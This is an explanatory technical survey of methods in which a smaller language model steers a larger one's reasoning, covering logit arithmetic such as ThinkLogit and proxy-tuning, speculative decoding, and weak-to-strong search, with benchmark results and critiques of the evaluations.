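# Steering a larger model's reasoning with a smaller model's outputs

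## What it means for a smaller model to guide a larger one

Most systems that pair two language models use the larger one to help the smaller one, or to replace it on hard questions. A smaller line of research runs the help the other way. A small, weak or differently trained model, the guide, supplies a signal that changes what a stronger model, the target, writes while it works on a problem. The target stays frozen throughout: nobody updates its weights, the numbers that it learned in training and that determine its behaviour. Influence of this kind is steering. (Researchers also use the word for editing a model's internal activations directly, which is a separate technique.)

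Several papers report gains from guiding a larger model with a smaller one, even when the smaller model solves fewer problems. Judging those gains requires some knowledge of how models produce text and how researchers score them.

### How a model writes an answer

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model takes everything written so far and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

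p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

Here z(i) is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the sampling temperature. The program then draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats.

In a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities at temperature 1 are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Halving the temperature raises the first token's probability to 0.87, and doubling it lowers that probability to 0.51, so a higher temperature produces more varied text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Adding 2 to the third token's logit at temperature 1 raises its probability from 0.09 to 0.42, equal to the first token's, so a guide that can change the logits can strongly influence which token is chosen.

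Each token also becomes part of the context for every later one, so a small change early in an answer can redirect the rest of it. This matters most when the model writes a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning before its final answer. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the target would have continued with "Now" or "We", but the guide makes "Wait" the most likely token, and the target goes back to check its work.

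Because sampling is random, the same model can reach different answers to the same problem. Self-consistency makes use of this variation by sampling several chains of thought and taking the most common final answer. Any steering method that uses extra computation has to be compared with self-consistency, which needs no second model.

### The tests and the scores

Four benchmarks come up repeatedly:

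- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a three-hour contest of 15 problems for high-school students who qualify through earlier rounds. The answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, as Inspect Evals' *AIME 2026* (2026), part of a public library of model tests, explains. Two sittings a year give 30 problems, so a single problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.
- MATH-500 consists of 500 competition-style mathematics problems across seven subjects and five levels of difficulty.
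- GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry with 198 four-way multiple-choice questions. They are the hardest part of a set of 448 on which, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled non-experts with web access reached only 34%.
- IFEval tests obedience to instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built it from 25 kinds of instruction and 541 prompts.

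The best current models score close to the maximum on two of these benchmarks, AIME and GPQA Diamond. The top scores are 98.13% in Vals AI's *AIME* (2026) and 95.45% in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026). Vals AI, a company that runs model evaluations, no longer tests new releases on either. Steering experiments mostly use much weaker targets. Qwen2.5-32B, the main target in Zhang and colleagues' paper, gets 14.6% on AIME 2024 and 36.9% on GPQA Diamond by itself. This leaves plenty of headroom, which is the gap between what a target achieves alone and the best achievable result. Gains on such a target may not carry over to a model that already solves nearly every problem.

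How researchers count a success matters as much as which test they use. Pass@1 is the share of problems that a model solves with a single sampled answer, often averaged over several samples to reduce noise. Pass@k is the share for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt at a problem independently has a 0.2 chance of success, 16 attempts all fail with probability 0.8^16, or about 0.03, so pass@16 is about 0.97.

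Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) described the standard way to estimate pass@k in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex. They draw n samples per problem, with n at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked at random from the n are all wrong. The score is the average over all problems.

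Pass@k rewards variety among a model's attempts. Two models can both have a pass@1 of 0.2 but differ widely in pass@16. If one solves the same fifth of the problems every time and never solves the rest, its pass@16 is also 0.2. If the other has a 0.2 chance of solving each problem on every attempt, its pass@16 is 0.97. A guide can therefore raise pass@16 by making the target's attempts more varied, even if the typical attempt is no better. Changing the temperature can have the same effect. For one Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A fair comparison therefore uses the best temperature for the unguided target as well.

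Pass@k also assumes that someone can recognise the right answer among the k, as programmers often can by running tests. Codex-S, a version of Codex with further training, solved 37.7% of problems with one sample and 77.5% when unit tests were used to choose from 100. Choosing by the model's own average log-probability instead gave 44.5%, so most of the gain depended on the unit tests.

Pass@16 can be nearly meaningless on multiple-choice questions. Someone guessing at random among four options has about a 99% chance (1 − 0.75^16) of being right at least once in 16 tries. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a pass@16 of only 83.84% for Phi-4-14B on GPQA Diamond. The model easily beats random guessing on a single try, but does worse over 16 tries because it repeats its wrong answers.

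Self-consistency avoids the problem of recognition because it chooses an answer by vote. However, the term is not always used this way. *Student Guides Teacher* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a baseline of ordinary repeated sampling scored by pass@16, which involves no vote.

### Where a guide can act

A guide can intervene at six points:

- Token scores: at each step, a program uses the guide's logits to adjust the target's before the softmax.
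- Choice of continuation: the target writes several possible next passages, and the guide's scores determine which one survives. All the words are still the target's.
- Opening text: the guide writes the first stretch of the answer and the target carries on from there.
- Inserted probe: a program breaks into the target's reasoning and adds a few words from the guide. Wang and colleagues use eight tokens.
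- Advice: the guide reads the problem and writes suggestions, which go into the target's prompt.
- Critique: the target drafts an answer, the guide comments on it, and the target revises.

These methods have different requirements. Adjusting token scores requires access to the target's logits and, if the two models come from different families, some way of matching their vocabularies. Advice and critiques are ordinary text, so they work even with a commercial model that users can reach only through an interface. Text also affects the target less directly, since it helps or harms only if the target uses it, while a shifted logit changes the probabilities themselves.

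### Two motives

One reason to guide a large model with a smaller one is to avoid the cost of training the large one. Developers usually train models to produce long, self-correcting chains of thought through reinforcement learning or fine-tuning on long worked solutions, and both are expensive for large models. Zhang and colleagues note that even a model of 1.5 billion parameters can need thousands of GPU hours of reinforcement learning. They propose using a small model that already has such training to steer a target model 21 times its size.

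The other motive is oversight. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) ask "how can weak supervisors control models much smarter than them?" They use a small model in place of the human supervisor. Their method, weak-to-strong generalisation, trains the stronger model on the weaker one's outputs, which steering does not do. Jin and colleagues bring the same concern to steering. They argue that a weak model that can't solve a problem or judge a finished answer may still be able to point out a missing condition or a boundary case that needs checking. The strong model can then work out the answer, provided the comment doesn't mislead it.

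The two motives, saving money and oversight, set different standards of success. If the goal is to save money, it should be enough that the guided target outperforms both models working alone and costs less than training the target would, even if the guide is better at math than the target. If the goal is oversight, the guide must not outperform the target on the task, because then it can't represent a weak overseer.

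### What "student", "teacher" and "weak" refer to

The papers use "teacher" and "student" in incompatible ways. Wang and colleagues call the weak model that gives help the "student" and the stronger model that receives it the "teacher". Burns and colleagues reverse the terms, describing a student "much more capable than the teacher". In the training method that Jin and colleagues build on their critiques, teacher and student are the same strong model, once with the critique in its context and once without.

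The ambiguity of "weak" is a bigger problem, because what a result shows depends on whether the word means smaller or less capable. Zhang and colleagues' guide has 1.5 billion parameters to the target's 32 billion, but it has had reasoning training that the target lacks. The guide is better at competition mathematics, scoring 16.2% to the target's 14.6% on AIME 2024 and 18.8% to 8.3% on AIME 2025, but worse on GPQA Diamond, at 28.9% to 36.9%.

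In Wang and colleagues' main pair, the guide and the target each have 4 billion parameters. The guide is worse at the task, scoring 13.3% on AIME 2024 against the target's 50.0%. In some further tests they use guides of 7 billion parameters, larger than the target. Whatever the guide's size, they want its architecture and training data to differ from the target's so that it does not make the same errors.

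The name of the field is unsettled. *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* (2026) describes small-model guidance as a paradigm for scalable oversight and cites Burns and colleagues in support. But scalable oversight usually means helping a weaker judge evaluate a stronger model, and Burns and colleagues explicitly contrast their work with it.

### When the large model helps the small one

The reverse arrangement is commoner. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Guidance, Online Reasoning*, list more than a dozen systems in which large and small models cooperate while answering. Some send hard questions to the large model, some hand over individual steps or tokens, and some ask it for hints. In just one of them do the authors describe a small model guiding a large one. (Their own paper is about improving small models, so the list probably leans that way.)

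In a typical case, *Speculative Thinking* (Yang, Yue and colleagues, 2025), a model of 1.5 billion parameters does most of the writing. When it starts a new paragraph with a word that signals hesitation, such as "wait", a model of 32 billion parameters takes over for a short stretch. Confusingly, the paper calls this large helper the target. Accuracy on MATH-500 rises from 83.2% to 89.4%, with about a fifth of the final text coming from the large model. On GPQA Diamond it rises from 33.8% to 41.9%, still far below the 61.6% that the large model gets alone. The method is attractive because it is cheaper than using the large model throughout. Accuracy improves because a better model wrote some of the difficult parts, an explanation that doesn't apply when the helper is the weaker model.

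A larger model can also score lower than the small model it guides. *MENTORCOLLAB* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a small model's next word with a large "mentor" model's at randomly chosen points. Where the two differ, each model writes a short continuation and a verifier picks one. Accuracy rose in 12 of 15 combinations of small model and subject, with an average gain of 3.0%. But the main experiments capped answers at 512 tokens, and the mentors, which reason at length, often reached the cap before finishing. On the MATH benchmark, the mentor Qwen3-14B scored 1.8% under that cap, against 43.6% for the small model Qwen3-8B-Base.

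### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding also uses a small model while a large one generates text, but it is designed not to affect the content. In *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022), the small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in parallel, which takes much less time than generating them one by one. On an 11-billion-parameter model, the method ran two to three times faster than a standard implementation.

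The acceptance rule ensures that the output follows the large model's distribution. Let q(x) be the small model's probability for a drafted token x, and p(x) the large model's. If q(x) is no greater than p(x), the program keeps the token. Otherwise it keeps the token with probability p(x)/q(x). After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the distribution proportional to max(0, p − q), which covers only the tokens that are more probable under the large model than under the small one.

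Suppose the large model gives token A a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.4, while the small model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The small model drafts A nine times in ten, and two thirds of those drafts are accepted, so A is output with probability 0.6. The rejected drafts, 0.3 of the total, are all replaced with B. Adding the 0.1 that the small model drafted as B gives B a probability of 0.4, so both probabilities match the large model's exactly. *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) extends the argument from one token to whole sequences by induction. The guarantee holds for any drafting model, even one that picks tokens at random. This is not steering, because a bad draft wastes time but doesn't change the distribution of answers.

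Engineers can relax the rule to gain more speed. *VIA-SD* (2026) describes a "lossy" version with an adjustable parameter, α, and setting α to zero restores the exact method. At other values, the small model's preferences can influence the text, in which case the drafter is also steering the larger model as a side effect of making it faster.

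## ThinkLogit, which adjusts the larger model's next-token probabilities

ThinkLogit is the method with which Zhang and colleagues make a large model stop, write "Wait" and go back over its work. It runs three models on the same text: the target, a small guide with training in long reasoning, and the small base model that the guide was before that training. At each step a program combines their logits:

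fused logits = target logits + α × (guide logits − small base logits)

The number α sets the strength of the guidance and is normally 1. Sampling then proceeds as usual, and all three models take the chosen token as input at the next step.

The subtraction matters because a small model's logits reflect its limited knowledge as well as its way of reasoning. The base model has much the same knowledge, so subtracting its logits cancels a good deal of it and leaves the change that the reasoning training made. Suppose the base model's logits for "Now", "We" and "Wait" are 1.0, 1.0 and 0.0, and the guide's are 0.5, 0.5 and 2.5. The shifts are then −0.5, −0.5 and +2.5, and adding them to the target's logits gives:

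| Token | Target logit | Shift | Fused logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 2.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| We | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Wait | 0.5 | +2.5 | 3.0 | 0.12 | 0.74 |

Adjusting only individual tokens can work because reasoning training itself seems to change few of them. Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured this in *RAST*, which proposes a method with the same formula. They took 50 solutions to MATH-500 problems, written by a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning, and fed them token by token to the same model as it was before that training. The earlier model's first choice matched the next token 95.2% of the time. The mismatches came mainly at words that begin a check, a new approach or backtracking from an error.

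### Why the difference acts as a reward

The formula looks ad hoc, but it follows from a standard way of describing fine-tuning, as a search for high reward with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let L(y) be the target's probability for token y in some fixed context, and r(y) a reward for choosing that token. The best distribution P is the one that maximises

Σ P(y) r(y) − β Σ P(y) log(P(y) / L(y))

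The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of P from L. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, and β sets how much each departure costs. Now define

P*(y) = L(y) exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Rewriting the objective in terms of P* turns it into β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of P from P*. The first part doesn't depend on P, and the second is smallest when P equals P*, so P* is the optimum.

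The same result, read backwards, extracts a reward from the two small models. Treat the guide S as the optimum that training reached from the base model S0. Then S(y) is proportional to S0(y) exp(r(y) / β), which means that r(y) equals β log(S(y) / S0(y)), apart from a constant. Putting this reward into P* gives

P*(y) ∝ L(y) × S(y) / S0(y)

Taking logarithms gives the ThinkLogit formula with α = 1, because logits are log-probabilities plus a constant that the softmax cancels. In the example above, the ratio multiplies the target's weight on "Wait" by about 12 and its weight on each of the other two tokens by 0.6. Using another α is equivalent to setting the penalty for departing from the target to β/α, so doubling α halves that penalty.

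There is a gap between this argument and what the program does. Training rewards whole answers, and the exact optimum over whole answers requires a sum over every answer the model could write, which is impossible to compute. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, who give the derivation in full, acknowledge that they normalise one token at a time as an approximation. This drops a factor that depends on what the target is likely to write after each token. In effect, the program chooses each token without looking ahead. (The same ratio can also score longer passages, as weak-to-strong search does.)

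The derivation holds for any fine-tuned model, whether or not the reward is a good one, because the reward is defined as the log ratio. A high reward means only that training made a token more likely, so the same arithmetic can also transfer unwanted behaviour to the larger model.

### Earlier uses of the formula

The formula, including α, comes from work on tone and offensive language. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) added the logits of an "expert" trained on harmless comments to those of GPT-2 Large and subtracted those of an "anti-expert" trained on toxic ones. Even with experts built from the smallest GPT-2, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 52% to 12%. Before adjusting the logits, the method removed every token to which the large model gave a low probability, so that the experts could only affect the choice among plausible ones.

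Contrastive decoding shows why such a precaution is useful. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) subtracted a small "amateur" model's log-probabilities from a large model's to steer the output away from repetition and incoherence, which they expected to be worse in small models. On its own, the subtraction can select absurd tokens. In one sentence about a person's birth, "NetMessage" scored highest of any token because its probability was 3 × 10⁻⁹ under the large model but only 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ under the small one. Li and colleagues therefore considered only tokens at least a tenth as probable as the large model's most probable token.

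Mitchell and colleagues used the arithmetic, which they call emulated fine-tuning, to study what large-scale pretraining and fine-tuning each contribute. They combined a large base model with the changes from fine-tuning a small one. With GPT-4 as the judge, this closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small fine-tuned model and the large one. Helpfulness improved less and depended more on the scale of the fine-tuning.

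*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) then tested the formula without α as a less compute-intensive substitute for fine-tuning. With a 7-billion-parameter chat model as the guide, this method, called proxy-tuning, closed 88% of the average gap between the base and chat versions of Llama 2 70B. That average includes toxicity and instruction-following, where the gap almost vanished. On arithmetic word problems, proxy-tuning closed only about half the gap, raising the score from 9.6% to 32.0%, compared with 51.8% for the 70B chat model.

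Liu and colleagues also point out that the terms can be regrouped:

fused logits = guide logits + (target logits − small base logits)

On this reading, the guide is the starting point, and the large model supplies whatever larger-scale pretraining adds. The fused system should therefore beat the guide alone, but in programming it usually didn't. A 7-billion-parameter code model solved 68.9% of one set of Python problems within ten attempts. Using it to guide the 13-billion-parameter base model gave 65.7%. That was far better than the base model's 33.7%, but anyone who already had the code model would have done better to use it by itself.

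One of their experiments did use a guide that was much weaker than the target, GPT-3.5. The questions were about events after GPT-3.5's training data ended. The guide was a 7-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues had trained further on news articles retrieved for those questions, so it had information that GPT-3.5 lacked. The guide got 37.2% right and GPT-3.5 got 54.2%, but the combination reached 56.5%. The answers were single letters, so the experiment didn't involve steering a chain of thought.

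### Results on six benchmarks

ThinkLogit applies the formula to answers thousands of tokens long. The main target is Qwen2.5-32B, and the guide is R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which DeepSeek made by training a small mathematics model on long solutions from its reasoning model R1. Besides AIME and GPQA Diamond, Zhang and colleagues used the hardest level of MATH-500, 200 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, and AMC23, a set of 40 problems from a mathematics contest easier than AIME. Scores are averaged over eight answers per problem, each limited to 8,192 tokens.

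| System | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC23 | MATH Level 5 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide alone (1.5B) | 16.2 | 18.8 | 51.2 | 47.5 | 28.9 | 36.2 | 33.1 |
| Target alone (32B) | 14.6 | 8.3 | 57.2 | 44.7 | 36.9 | 48.3 | 35.0 |
| ThinkLogit | 22.5 | 19.2 | 62.2 | 55.3 | 41.8 | 54.1 | 42.5 |
| ThinkLogit-DPO | 22.1 | 21.7 | 63.7 | 58.5 | 42.4 | 52.4 | 43.5 |
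| Fine-tuned 32B, 1,000 examples | 32.9 | 25.4 | 70.0 | 72.2 | 51.9 | 58.0 | 51.7 |
| Fine-tuned 32B, 800,000 examples | 45.8 | 35.0 | 76.9 | 72.7 | 55.6 | 75.4 | 60.2 |

ThinkLogit raises the target's mean score by 7.5 points, which closes about 30% of the gap to the better of the two fine-tuned models. Some of this gain comes from ability the guide already had. On AIME 2025, the score rises from 8.3% to 19.2%, but the guide alone gets 18.8%. With 30 problems and eight answers to each, the fused system gets only one more answer right than the guide, out of 240. A stricter baseline takes the better score of the guide and the target on each test, and ThinkLogit beats its mean of 37.5% by 5 points.

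On AMC23, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, the fused system beats the target by about 5 or 6 points even though the guide is clearly worse than the target. Since the guide can't simply be supplying better answers, it seems more likely that its reasoning patterns help the target use knowledge that the guide lacks.

However, the experiments lack a baseline that gives the target the same amount of computation. The July 2025 version of the paper reports average answer lengths on AIME 2025 of 1,103 tokens for the target and 5,977 with ThinkLogit, so the target could write five answers and take a majority vote using about as many tokens as one guided answer. Zhang and colleagues show that four guided samples have a higher pass@k on this test than 16 from the target, and describe this as a fourfold gain in sample efficiency. But the four guided answers use more tokens, roughly 24,000 against 17,600.

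Ouyang and colleagues found a similar pattern with guides trained by reinforcement learning. On six mathematics benchmarks, a 14-billion-parameter guide raised Qwen2.5-32B from a mean of 45.3% to 56.2%, close to the 58.8% of a 32-billion-parameter model that had the same kind of training itself. But the guide alone averages 53.5%, so the large model adds less than 3 points to it. With a 7-billion-parameter guide the fused system averages 53.7% and the guide 50.9%. (The unguided target used greedy decoding and the other systems sampled, so the comparison with the target isn't exact.)

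Replacing the 1.5-billion-parameter guide with a 7-billion-parameter one also raises ThinkLogit's score, from 22.5% to 35.8% on AIME 2024 and from 62.2% to 69.9% on AMC23. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the method transfers reasoning ability as well as style. They don't give the larger guide's own scores beside these figures, so it is unclear how much the target model contributed.

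### A target that already reasons well

The hardest test uses a target that already writes long chains of thought, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (in the last row of the table). The guide is DeepScaleR-1.5B, a version of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with further reinforcement learning, so the subtraction here isolates the effect of that further training. On AIME 2024, the guide scores 30.0%, the target 45.8% and the fused system 47.5%. On AIME 2025, the guide scores 23.8%, the target 35.0% and the fused system 37.9%.

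These figures are the most direct evidence on whether a weaker model can improve a capable one, and the gains are small. There were four extra correct answers out of 240 on the first test and seven on the second, and sampling noise could account for either. Both tests showed a gain, which is mildly encouraging, but establishing an effect of this size would take far more problems.

In another experiment, the guide was slightly worse than an untrained target. One-Shot-RLVR-1.5B, trained by reinforcement learning on one or two problems, raised Qwen2.5-32B's score from 14.6% to 17.5% on AIME 2024 and from 8.3% to 11.2% on AIME 2025. In the 2025 version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues also report this pair's results on AMC23, where pass@1 stayed at 57.2% and pass@8 fell from 90% to 85%.

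### Strength, warm-up and length

The method depends heavily on settings that the derivation leaves open. Zhang and colleagues varied them in the 2025 version, with these results:

| Setting | AIME 2025 | AMC23 | Average tokens on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target alone | 8.3 | 57.2 | 1,103 |
| ThinkLogit, α = 1 | 19.2 | 62.2 | 5,977 |
| ThinkLogit, α = 0.5 | 5.8 | 36.6 | 4,282 |
| ThinkLogit, α = 1.5 | 13.3 | 41.9 | 4,875 |
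| ThinkLogit without warm-up | 17.9 | 50.9 | 6,795 |
| Target forced to continue | 7.1 | 49.1 | 8,003 |

With half the guidance (α = 0.5), the fused system performs worse than the target alone (α = 0). This is surprising because one might expect half the guidance to give roughly half the benefit. In the earlier example, "Wait" and "Now" tie at 0.38 when α = 0.5. Perhaps guidance of that strength often makes the target interrupt itself without making it complete the check, but nobody has tested this explanation.

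Other versions of the formula are less sensitive to the strength setting. Ouyang and colleagues got reasonably good results on MATH-500 with strengths from 0.3 to 1.5. The difference may come from how the guides were trained. Theirs was trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, which changes few tokens, while the ThinkLogit guide learned from 800,000 long solutions in another model's style. The 2026 version of ThinkLogit uses α = 1 for every pair of models and every benchmark without further tuning, so the setting at least carries over between pairs.

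ThinkLogit applies no guidance during the first 100 tokens of each answer, a period called the warm-up. Zhang and colleagues added it because guidance from the first token often led to repetitive text. Without it, ThinkLogit scores 50.9% on AMC23, below the unguided target. The 2026 version gives the formula without mentioning a warm-up, but the two versions report identical main scores on the tests they share. Anyone trying to reproduce the results should probably include the warm-up.

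The last row of the table tests whether the gains come simply from longer answers. Budget forcing replaced the target's end marker with "Wait" each time the target produced it. The answers grew to nearly the full 8,192 tokens, and accuracy fell. Zhang and colleagues report that the model often just restated its conclusion in a loop. Putting one long worked solution in the prompt also lengthened the answers and lowered accuracy. So neither longer answers nor the word "Wait" is enough to explain the gains.

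This control is better evidence than Zhang and colleagues' count of words associated with checking, backtracking and trying alternatives. Such words are rare in the target's own answers and common in its guided answers. But the guide's shift makes those words more likely, so they would become more common even if the checks achieved nothing.

### Training the guide on the target's mistakes

An off-the-shelf guide has not been trained on the target's outputs, and it may push the target away from answers that were already right. ThinkLogit-DPO is meant to correct this by training the guide further with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers and raises a model's probability of the preferred answer relative to the other.

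Zhang and colleagues sampled five solutions from each model to every problem in a set of harder MATH training problems, then paired correct solutions from one model with incorrect solutions from the other. The guide's solution was the correct one in about 43,000 pairs, and the target's was in about 12,000. They trained the guide on 10,000 pairs drawn at random from the combined pool. Training on pairs where the guide is correct should make it change the target's probabilities more where it can fix the target's errors, and training on the other pairs should make it change them less where the target is reliable.

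The mean score on the six benchmarks rises from 42.5% to 43.5%. The gain comes mostly from mathematics, and LiveCodeBench falls from 54.1% to 52.4%, which Zhang and colleagues put down to training on mathematics alone. They also tried other training data and compared the results on AMC23, where the unguided target scores 57.2% and ThinkLogit with the original guide 62.2%:

| Training for the guide | AMC23 |
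|---|---|
| DPO on both groups of pairs | 63.7 |
| DPO on the guide's own correct and incorrect solutions | 58.8 |
| DPO only on pairs where the guide was right | 57.2 |
| DPO only on pairs where the target was right | 51.9 |
| Fine-tuning on correct solutions from R1 | 60.9 |
| Fine-tuning on the guide's own correct solutions | 55.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the target's correct solutions | 44.7 |

The paper compares these variants with the best one and concludes that both groups of pairs are necessary. However, six of the seven kinds of training make the guide worse than it was untrained, and four leave the system no better than the target alone. The seventh raises accuracy from 62.2% to 63.7%, or five more correct answers out of 320. Fine-tuning on the target's short solutions lowers accuracy the most, presumably because it removes the long reasoning that made the guide useful.

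### Other model families

When the target and guide have different vocabularies, Zhang and colleagues match each token to the one in the other vocabulary with the smallest edit distance, meaning the fewest single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. They need to build this mapping only once for each pair of vocabularies.

With the mapping, the same Qwen guide raised the MATH-500 scores of three targets from other developers: Llama-3.3-70B, OLMo-2-32B and EXAONE-3.5-32B. EXAONE gained the most, at 25.9 points. These runs used greedy decoding, with one answer per problem. They show that the logit adjustment can work when the two models' vocabularies match only roughly, but they covered only mathematics, the guide's strongest subject, so they don't show whether this holds in other subjects.

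Another option is to convert each model's predictions into next-byte predictions, which removes the need to match tokens. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) uses this method to apply proxy-tuning to Llama 3.1, and the proxy-tuned model consistently beats both the base model and the small tuned one.

The guide's shifts may not suit the target even when the two models share a vocabulary. Ouyang and colleagues compared the shifts that reinforcement learning produced in models of different sizes and found that guidance recovered more of the benefit of training when the shifts pointed in similar directions. It is hard to use this similarity to predict how well guidance will work, because measuring the target's own shift requires a trained version of the target, which the method is meant to make unnecessary.

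### Speed and failures

Running the two small models slows generation by about 25%, from 10.1 to 7.6 tokens a second. They need little extra memory, since all three models, with 35 billion parameters in total, fit on the same two graphics processors as the 32-billion-parameter model alone. Zhang and colleagues attribute the slowdown mainly to their prototype, which runs the models one after another, and expect it to shrink if the models run in parallel. Mitchell and colleagues made generation with emulated fine-tuning about 2.5 times faster by using speculative decoding, with the small fine-tuned model as the drafter.

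Answer length affects response time more than speed per token does. At the rates and lengths reported for AIME 2025, an average answer takes the target just under two minutes alone and about 13 minutes with ThinkLogit. A fine-tuned reasoning model also writes long answers, so this delay comes with long reasoning in general. Still, ThinkLogit saves money on training but costs more to run on every question.

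Long answers also give the system more chances to make mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues describe three kinds. In a geometry problem, the fused system set up the right equations but missed the idea that would have solved them. It then restated the same condition for over 1,000 tokens before guessing. In a game in which players remove one or four counters from a pile, it correctly worked out that 21 is a winning position but then listed 21 among the losing ones. Because of this error, it missed a simple repeating pattern and went back to checking the 2,024 positions one by one.

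In the third case, the system had to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the rows, read as numbers, add up to 999 and the columns add up to 99. It started by wrongly assuming that the digits in each row sum to 9, which does give a column total of 99. But the row total requires all six digits to sum to 27, so the top row must sum to 8 and the bottom row to 19. The system found the contradiction but didn't drop the assumption, and it kept rereading the question and rechecking the example until it ran out of space.

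In each case the guide's influence stayed at full strength after it had stopped being useful. A guide that has learned to write "Wait" keeps making "Wait" more likely even when nothing is left to check, and a 1.5-billion-parameter guide can't supply an idea that the target lacks. Zhang and colleagues suggest lowering α when the text starts repeating, but they have not tried it.

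## Weak-to-strong search, which uses small models to choose among continuations

A guide can also influence the target by choosing among its continuations, without changing its next-token probabilities. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) has the target write several continuations and uses a pair of small models to decide which ones to keep. The paper tests this method on style and helpfulness. Later work applies it to competition mathematics, where the results are more mixed.

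### Chunk-level beam search

The two small models are a tuned one, which is the guide, and the same model before that tuning. The procedure, chunk-level beam search, has three settings: the number of partial answers kept (W), the number of continuations sampled from each (K) and the length of each continuation in tokens (L). It runs as follows:

1. The target samples K continuations, or chunks, from each of the W partial answers, which makes WK candidates.
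2. The small models read each candidate from the beginning. Its score is its log-probability under the tuned model minus its log-probability under the untuned one.
3. The program keeps the W candidates with the highest scores and discards the rest.
4. These steps repeat until every surviving answer is complete, and the program returns the one with the highest score.

Suppose chunk A has a log-probability of −12 under the tuned model and −15 under the untuned one, while chunk B has −9 and −10. Subtracting gives A a score of 3 and B a score of 1, so the search ranks A higher, even though B is about 20 times likelier under the tuned model. Tuning made A about 20 times likelier than it had been, and B less than three times. B is probable mainly because it is ordinary text that was already likely under the untuned model, and the target model can produce such text without guidance.

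The score is the running total of the log ratio over the whole answer so far. By the same derivation that turns the log ratio into a reward, this total estimates how good the finished answer will be. The estimate assumes that an ideally tuned small model writes the rest, but the target model does. Zhou and colleagues accept that the search may not achieve the predicted value and treat the score as an approximation.

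### Access and cost

The procedure never uses the target's logits. It only needs the target to continue a given text, so it works with a commercial model whose interface accepts a partial answer. The target and the small models can have different vocabularies, because the program converts each chunk to plain text, which the small models then split into their own tokens.

Sampling from the target also limits the damage a guide can do. Contrastive decoding needed a special rule to exclude absurd tokens, but here the guide can only choose among passages that the target has generated. For the same reason, it can't introduce an idea that the target never samples.

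With W and K both set to 4, the target model generates 16 chunks at every step, so one answer takes about as much generation as 16 ordinary ones. The natural comparison is therefore best-of-16, which samples 16 complete answers and takes the one with the highest score. Best-of-16 is the same algorithm with a single chunk of unlimited length. Shorter chunks let the search abandon a bad start early, but they require more calls to the models. Zhou and colleagues used 100-token chunks with GPT-3.5 because the commercial interface had to reprocess the whole text at each call.

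### The 2024 experiments

The first guides were versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, tuned to write positive film reviews or good summaries of Reddit posts. Separate reward models supplied the preferences for tuning and scored the results.

With Llama 2 7B as the target, best-of-16 raised the average sentiment score from 1.86 to 3.12, and chunk-level search with the same number of samples raised it to 4.05. On summaries, the corresponding scores were 0.65, 1.08 and 1.61. Sentiment is a poor test of weak guides because the guide, a tuned GPT-2, scored about 4.6 by itself. Summarisation is a better test because most of the targets were stronger than the guide. Search also beat logit arithmetic on summaries, but logit arithmetic with a well-chosen strength did better on sentiment, perhaps because changing a few words is often enough to make a review positive.

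Zhou and colleagues then used two off-the-shelf pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, Zephyr and Tulu, to guide instruction-tuned targets of up to 70 billion parameters. They tested the guided models on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 requests on which GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one of its own. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons a model wins, adjusted for answer length. Alone, the Zephyr guide had a win rate of 13.2% and the Tulu guide 9.5%.

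| Target | Alone | Zephyr, best-of-N | Zephyr, search | Tulu, best-of-N | Tulu, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10.1 | 13.1 | 13.7 | 11.6 | 13.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 16.2 | 17.6 | 19.1 | 16.7 | 19.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22.9 | 25.4 | 27.2 | 22.4 | 26.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.4 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 36.0 | 39.1 |
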